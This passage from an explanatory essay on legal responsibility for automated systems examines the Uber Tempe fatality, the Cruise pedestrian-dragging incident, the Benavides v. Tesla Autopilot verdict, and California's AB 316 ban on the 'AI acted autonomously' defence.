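The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the situation on a closed course with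 a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### Learned parts and written rules

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports that Uber's system used machine learning to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths. The public documents do not show exactly where the learned part of the prediction ended. But the NTSB describes the discarded history, the missing goal for jaywalkers, the one-second delay, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo brakes as features of the design. People chose these features, and others could have questioned them before the crash.

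The NTSB recorded the classifier's output at each moment but did not trace its changes of classification to the training data or any other cause. It regarded such errors as expected in a system under development and faulted Uber for not guarding against them. This approach is sensible for preventing another crash, because a company can add a safeguard without knowing why a network fails. Wang and colleagues' rule assigns a failure to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety went wrong. In this case, that would be the classifier or its training data, the part of the system that the investigation explained least.

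The final report is also inconsistent about this error. In one passage, the NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, but in its analysis it treats the wrong classification and the missing goal as separate limitations. If the first account is right, a design decision caused the misclassification as well as the missing goal. If the second is right, a learned component failed for reasons nobody has published.

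Uber could fix the written rules directly. Its revised software kept an object's history when the classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and left Volvo's emergency braking on after changing its own radar frequency. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her.

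However, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual reports behind its final report, notes that this version contained other changes. The simulation therefore cannot show that the new rules alone would have saved her, particularly since the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber told investigators that removing the delay had not produced more false alarms, but it was then testing its cars at no more than 25 miles per hour.

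### What the NTSB found, and what it can do about it

The NTSB is an independent federal agency. Congress requires it to determine the probable cause of each accident it investigates and to issue safety recommendations. Companies and public bodies with relevant knowledge can take part in its investigations as parties. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to this one, and an Uber executive and a Volvo director belonged to the group that examined the automation. The NTSB relied on Uber for the system's data and for a playback of what the sensors had recorded. It checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but these did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

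The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records showed that a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

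The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash. Automation complacency is the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the inward-facing cameras, although their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety.

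The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test vehicles with an operator on board.

Although the probable cause concerns Vasquez's conduct, all six recommendations went to organisations. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make developers submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to make developers submit testing applications that include a plan for inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up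 a formal safety management system.

None of this was binding. In its covering letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2019) said only that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days", and NHTSA (2020) replied the following March. When the NTSB published its findings, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had still not changed its requirements for testing with an operator on board.

The findings also have limited use in court, because federal law prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Herzberg's family could not have cited the report in such a suit to prove that Uber's software discarded her tracking history. They would have needed other evidence, such as Uber's records and the testimony of its engineers.

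### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with the family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. Ryan and colleagues add that Uber did not admit liability and preferred to call the case "resolved". They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test how civil liability applies to this kind of system.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The decision on charges therefore went to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. In a short letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Polk wrote the letter in March,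 more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the law-journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

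Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. They said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

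Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She had some control over the outcome, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But prosecutors charged only her, and Uber had reason to expect her inattention.

### Mapping the duties

Ryan and colleagues, most of them safety engineers and philosophers at the University of York, tried to show how Vasquez's duties depended on other people's. Each statement in their model has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" and specifies the sense of responsibility. They first diagram who was supposed to do what before the crash. They then mark how each task fell short, using terms such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" adapted from studies of industrial hazards. Finally, they replace some of these role responsibilities with causal, moral or legal ones. The table summarizes their findings, and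 they count all seven items in it as causes of the crash.

| What went wrong | Who was involved | Duty identified | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator was inattentive | Vasquez | To follow her training; also a legal duty | Guilty plea |
| Uber did little to monitor operators | Uber | None | Not tested |
| Uber did little risk analysis | Uber | Good practice in risk assessment; no known legal duty | Not tested |
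| Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking | Uber | Good practice in risk assessment; no known legal duty | Not tested |
| Uber had a poor safety culture | Uber | Good safety practice; no known legal duty | Not tested |
| State and federal oversight was weak | Regulators and lawmakers | None available | None |
| The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk | Herzberg | A legal duty | None |

"No known legal duty" presumably means that no specific rule applied, because the ordinary law of negligence might well have required Uber to take reasonable care. No court ever decided whether it did. The absence of specific rules may also help explain why Polk saw no basis for a prosecution, though she does not mention it in her letter.

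In the model, poor risk assessment at Uber led to a system that recognised the danger late and so warned the operator late. The charge against Vasquez left out this chain of causes. An earlier warning might have made her look up and would have given her more time to act, but the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Ryan and colleagues argue that Uber's failures in its own roles increased the burden on Vasquez in hers. Her lawyer made a similar point when asking for a lighter sentence, but nobody from Uber had to answer it as a defendant.

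Ryan and colleagues' moral judgements are less convincing. They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for the inadequate risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. This may well excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a weak excuse for the company, whose managers could have relieved the pressure. The model cannot separate the engineer from the company because it treats Uber as a single actor. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the public material does not name the individuals involved, so we know about the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history, but not who wrote it, who approved it or whether anyone objected.

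## The Cruise pedestrian accident in San Francisco, 2023

When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel. By 2023 Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was selling rides in driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October that year, one of these cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the street. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

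The most detailed public account of what went wrong inside the car is a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise (2024) published it together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) combines the two reports into one timeline and adds criticism from a safety engineer's perspective.

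### The first impact

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car had been tracking her for half a minute. Its prediction model, a deep-learning network, predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she crossed that lane. The prediction was correct, but she then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

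The system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were now consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would obstruct the Cruise car, not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck the pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The system kept losing track of her as she tumbled. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact because it detected something it could not identify in the road ahead, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

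Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact completely. When the Nissan hit her two seconds earlier, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point of impact, judging from the logged speeds. It could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at about 1.3 m/s². If it had taken a full second to react, it would have needed only about 2 m/s².

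Exponent also compared the car with a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. The industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so human reaction times are a weak excuse for this car. He adds that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down, but this car accelerated.

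### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was and chose a response, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had hit. The car was supposed to either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The software's error about where the pedestrian was affected its response, but its failure to recognise her did not, because it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person.

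To work out where the car had been hit, the software used its record of nearby objects from just before the impact. By then the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. It therefore registered a side impact, which triggered the response of pulling over, when a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

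It was also wrong about where the car was. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but the digital map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Pulling over was the correct response to the situation as the software represented it: a side impact, a car that still had to reach the edge of the road, and no tracked person in its path. After about a twentieth of a second at rest, the car moved off and reached 7.7 miles per hour with the pedestrian underneath.

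The car's sensors recorded evidence against this picture throughout. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the system briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had activated when the left front wheel ran over her. Two seconds into the pull-over, traction control also activated because her body was resisting the car's movement. Finally, the software registered a mismatch between the wheel speeds as a wheel problem, still with no record of a person under the car. It entered a degraded state, a mode for malfunctions, which stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that without this response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

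Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around a car and advise it. They connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. According to an interviewer's notes, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and could "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the staff's approval before moving. Even Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

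### Tracing the error to its authors

Under Wang and colleagues' earliest-stage rule, the dragging goes back at least to the system's poor tracking of the pedestrian. The mislabelled map was a separate contributing error. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults. Koopman calls such cases functional insufficiencies, meaning every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

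In Tempe, the NTSB identified the written rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. Exponent's published analysis is much less specific about why Cruise's system lost track of the pedestrian, and its summary does not explain why the map was wrong. Exponent did review documents in which Cruise set out and justified its criteria for pulling over. That is more than the Ariane investigators found in the source code, but the public version of the analysis omits the documents' contents.

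Cruise staff thought it unreasonable to expect a system to anticipate such an accident, and Koopman quotes the company's phrase "insane hypothetical". The accident was unusual, since the pedestrian tumbled over one car and landed in front of another. But Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the danger more simply, as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Engineers could have tested for that with a dummy, without anticipating the earlier collision with the Nissan.

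### An investigation the company paid for

Cruise and General Motors hired Quinn Emanuel, which started work on 25 October, the day after California suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise separately hired Exponent to find the technical cause.

Exponent's engineers inspected the car, spent several days at Cruise going through its data frame by frame, and interviewed the company's engineers. They relied on information from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. They did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and their remit did not cover Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. It learned about two of the remote operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

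Cruise disclosed part of the cause in its November 2023 recall report, where it wrote that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Yet it entered "not reported" in the field for the cause of the defect. The public learned about the mislabelled map, the hidden sensors and the legs in the camera image only from Exponent's analysis in January 2024.

Cruise did not publish the investigation report entirely by choice. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, was considering penalties against the company, and a CPUC judge had ordered it to file the report with its settlement proposal. Cruise released the report a few days before the deadline, with much of Exponent's analysis blacked out to protect confidential business information.

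Several outsiders distrusted the two reports. Stanford CIS (2024) described Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants". Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city's transport agency told the CPUC that the reports were not an accurate or complete account and asked it to gather more evidence before settling. The CPUC declined to conduct its own investigation, SFist (2024) reported.

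The analysis is most persuasive in its findings against the client, such as those on the false side impact and the map. Its conclusion that the first impact may have been unavoidable deserves more suspicion, because it favours Cruise and fits poorly with the stopping calculation.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, nevertheless lists the internal investigation and its publication among the reasons for settling the case. Companies therefore have some incentive to commission and publish such investigations, even if prosecutors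 later reach harsher conclusions than the hired investigators did.

### Who answered, and for what

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had dragged the pedestrian, or had access to that information. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise staff tried to play a full video, planning to rely on it instead of describing what happened. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody in those meetings mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day, but left the dragging out of its written report and out of another report eight days later.

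| Consequence | Date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California suspended Cruise's permits | 24 October 2023 | None | Driving and misrepresentation |
| Cruise recalled 950 driving systems | November 2023 | None | Driving |
| Cruise settled with the pedestrian | By May 2024 | Reportedly $8–12 million | Her injuries |
| CPUC penalty | June 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information |
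| NHTSA penalty | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department fine | November 2024 | $500,000 | False report |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the cars were unsafe because one had tried to pull over with a person underneath, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing that movement. The department said the video it saw ended at the first stop. Cruise employees said they had played the full version, and Quinn Emanuel could not establish which version the officials saw.

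The recall covered only how the car responded after a collision. Cruise wrote that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it was. The update did not address the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian or its failure to anticipate that the Nissan would hit her. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise no longer having cars on public roads (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency made no finding on whether the car should have avoided the first impact.

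The pedestrian received by far the largest known payment. Fortune (2024) reported that it was between $8 million and $12 million, citing a person with knowledge of the settlement. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the exact amount and date were unclear. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Cruise had been negligent or its software defective.

The three government penalties come to about $2.1 million, all of it for what Cruise told or failed to tell officials:

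- The CPUC charged $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. Cruise had originally offered $75,000.
- NHTSA's *Consent Order* added duties to its penalty. For at least two years, Cruise had to report regularly on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations.
- The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for three years, on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

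Cruise's reporting failures were probably easier to punish than its car's driving because the reporting duties were specific. NHTSA's rules required a description of events before, during and after a crash, and Cruise had left out part of that description. A regulator seeking to penalise the driving would first have had to establish what a driverless car ought to do after hitting something it cannot identify.

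Individuals at Cruise also seem to have faced consequences more for how the accident was reported than for how the car drove. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Prosecutors counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible for the false reporting had left. Neither prosecutors nor regulators named anyone responsible for the collision software or the map. San Francisco police considered the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault.

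General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. This was a business decision rather than a penalty, though the accident and the suspension had already forced Cruise to abandon its expansion plans.

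## Benavides v. Tesla and American liability law

Uber and Cruise settled with the victims or their families, so no court had to decide whether their software was defective. Tesla went to trial over a fatal crash in Florida after rejecting a $60 million settlement offer (Electrek, 2026). On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami returned a verdict of about $243 million against the company. The law firm WSHB calls it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot.

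Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, but a human driver must supervise it at all times. It uses trained networks to interpret camera images, though the plaintiffs won without showing that any of those networks had made a particular mistake.

### What the car and the driver did

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. CBT News reports that the car crossed the junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

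McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was driving faster than the speed he had set. Pressing the pedal overrode the cruise control, so it would not brake for an obstacle, but the automatic steering stayed on. Autopilot was not then designed to stop for stop signs or red lights. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering function only on limited-access highways, which this road was not, but the software let McGee switch it on. He had also triggered Autopilot's warnings for inattentive drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

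McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if there was something in front of it. He was wrong, and much of the trial concerned how far Tesla was to blame for his mistake.

### The claims that reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla after settling with McGee. American law recognises three main kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing claim before the trial. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its maker's design, as a cracked brake disc does. This category fits trained networks badly, because every car with the same software version has the same network. If one copy misreads a junction, the others will probably misread it in the same way.

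The other two claims went to trial. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let people use it on roads it was not built for and did too little to keep them watching the road. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about its limits, while the company's advertising and its chief executive, Elon Musk, encouraged people to trust it. Tesla blamed McGee, an approach that had worked before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School. The plaintiffs in that case, however, were not bystanders. In a 70-page opinion, Bloom held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective even though McGee had been careless.

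### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests for a design defect, and Florida's standard jury instructions contain wording for both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. The plaintiff has to prove what consumers expect and that the product fell short. Advertisements, the product's name and the manual are relevant evidence, but the network's internal workings are not. The maker gains little by arguing that its network is unpredictable, since consumers presumably don't expect their cars to behave unpredictably.

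The consumer-expectations test is hard to apply to a new technology because ordinary people may have no definite expectations of it, or unrealistic ones. California's Supreme Court therefore limited the test in 1994, in *Soule v. General Motors*, to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe the product should have been. Most jurors know that a car should not drive through a T-junction at 62 miles per hour, but they may not know how reliably a driver-assistance system should recognise a parked SUV while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

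The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits, and usually with a safer alternative. Courts weigh several factors and seldom calculate anything, but the basic comparison can be written as an inequality. A design without some precaution is defective if

B < (p₀ − p₁)L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, including any usefulness the product loses, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of an accident without it and with it, and L is the harm an accident does.

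Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot could add a water sensor that slows the robot on wet floors. The sensor costs $200 per robot and reduces the chance that a robot injures somebody during its working life from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. If an average injury costs $300,000, the sensor prevents $300 of expected harm for $200, so the design without it fails the test. To prove this, a plaintiff needs accident records or tests on wet floors, but nobody has to find out how the network represents friction.

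The proof gets much harder if the only possible precaution is a better network. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American product law, generally requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A plaintiff would then have to show that the maker could have trained a network that handled wet floors without causing worse accidents elsewhere. An expert would need the training data to retrain the network, and retraining might well make it worse at something else, as happened with the box-pushing robot.

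Florida is easier on plaintiffs in this respect. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), its Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test and declined to require proof of an alternative design, although either side may offer evidence of one.

### Why nobody had to explain the network

The plaintiffs' case against Autopilot concerned design decisions that people at Tesla had made outside the trained networks: which roads the system would work on, how it would check that drivers were paying attention, and what to tell customers. General Motors had made safer choices with Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, which worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Also in 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

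Under Wang and colleagues' earliest-stage rule, an investigator would have to establish whether the system had detected the SUV and, if so, why it neither braked nor warned McGee. The jury instead had to decide whether the design, the warnings or both were a legal cause of the harm, meaning a substantial contribution but not necessarily the only or first one.

Tesla still had a serious argument about causation. It argued that McGee's foot had overridden the system, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. This is a good answer to the complaint that Autopilot failed to brake, but a weaker one to the complaint that Autopilot was available on that road at all. McGee might not have looked for his phone if he had been steering the car himself, and the jury could judge that from what it knew about drivers.

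Florida courts sometimes let plaintiffs treat a malfunction in normal use as evidence of a defect, even if nobody can identify the part that failed. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. Such a presumption could help people injured by a system whose network nobody can interpret. They would still have to show that the product malfunctioned, which is hard when every part worked as designed, as in the Cruise accident.

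The plaintiffs' approach in *Benavides* depends on a missing safeguard that jurors can understand. Geofencing, or restricting a system to certain places, was an obvious candidate because Tesla said the system was meant for highways. Someone hit by a fully driverless car on a street where the company intended it to drive might not be able to identify such a safeguard. That plaintiff would probably have to argue that the car drove worse than a competent person or a rival's car would have. This argument doesn't require anyone to interpret the neural network either, but it does need a standard for good driving, which neither the courts nor the regulators supplied in the Cruise case.

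### The crash data

The plaintiffs eventually got some evidence of what the car had perceived. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker, who found traces of the package on the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held the data all along. The Washington Post published a detailed account of the recovery in August 2025.

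The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealing evidence and misleading the police officer who investigated the crash. Tesla denied hiding anything, and one of its lawyers blamed the episode on clumsiness.

The plaintiffs used the recorded data to argue that the system had detected the danger ahead and had neither braked nor warned McGee. Tesla cited the same data to support its account that a speeding driver had overridden the car. Neither side could use the data to establish why the networks responded as they did.

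Investigators in the Uber and Cruise cases also depended on the company for the record of what the software had perceived, but the NTSB and the regulators had official powers. Private plaintiffs rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery works badly if a company does not know, or does not admit, what it has. A plaintiff with less money for experts might have gone to trial with no record of the car's perception. Engineers have proposed standard event recorders for robots, partly for this reason.

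### How the jury divided the fault

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | | $129 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129 million | $42.6 million |
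| Punitive damages against Tesla | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. McGee was not a defendant at the trial, and his earlier settlement limits what they can get from him. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have owed less than the $60 million it had refused to pay.

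The jurors had no formula for setting Tesla's share of the fault at 33 per cent. They compared a driver who was not looking with a company that had designed and sold the system he trusted. This method is imprecise, but it lets a court recognise both failings, whereas the criminal case over the Tempe crash dealt only with Rafaela Vasquez's conduct. Elish's concern about moral crumple zones applies less to the Florida verdict. McGee received most of the fault, but he had much more control over the crash than a driverless car's passengers would have.

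Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant for its own conduct and discourage others from copying it, so the jury's percentages of fault do not reduce them. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than for proving a defect. Punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes.

### Tesla's challenge to the verdict

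In August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla argued in its 71-page motion that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law", according to Electrek. It also argued that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Bloom denied the request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

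Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The Chamber and other business groups asked the court to vacate the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", and suggest that a jury should not be able, after an accident, to require a safeguard that most cars lack.

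This argument has some merit, since a carmaker cannot easily plan for safeguards that different juries might demand. But industry custom is a poor guide for a new technology. Few companies sold systems like Autopilot in 2019, and if courts required only what was standard among them, the least cautious companies could help set the standard.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The foundation often supports businesses in court. Its second argument is weaker than it looks, because the jury's percentages describe how much each party's fault contributed to the harm, and a company can behave very badly while contributing only a third. The main dispute is whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible. Tesla can cite its warnings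 to drivers, and the plaintiffs can reply that Tesla knew people ignored them and left the system available on unsuitable roads.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to enter judgment for the company or order a new trial. Failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. If it were based on Tesla's share, it would cut the punitive damages to about $127.7 million and the total to about $170 million.

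A ruling for the plaintiffs would not bind other states, whose tests for a defect differ. Even in Florida, state courts have the final say on state product law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature has tried to settle part of the question in advance. Its *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added one section to the Civil Code, effective at the start of 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

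Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. That would include the warehouse robot, a driverless car and a software agent.

The act still lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

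If the warehouse robot slides on a wet floor in California and injures a visitor, the act prevents its maker from escaping liability by arguing that the robot itself chose to brake late. The maker can still argue that a falling pallet caused the injury, or that the warehouse ignored an instruction to use the robot only on dry floors. If accused of negligence, it can also argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what an update would do to the robot's braking on wet tile. This last defense is close to Matthias's argument.

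Courts may have trouble separating the barred defence from the permitted ones, because "the system acted autonomously" and "nobody could have foreseen what it would do" can rest on the same evidence. The act also creates no new liability, so the visitor still has to prove negligence or a defect, and may still need records that only the maker has.

Such a law would not have affected Tesla's main arguments in *Benavides*. Tesla blamed McGee and never claimed that Autopilot had caused the crash on its own. The California act expressly allows defendants to present evidence of another person's fault.

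### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would do more for plaintiffs. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, allowing claims such as defective design and failure to warn, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The federal Attorney General, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all sue. The Act would answer the objection that software is not a product, but plaintiffs would still find it hard to prove a defect. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

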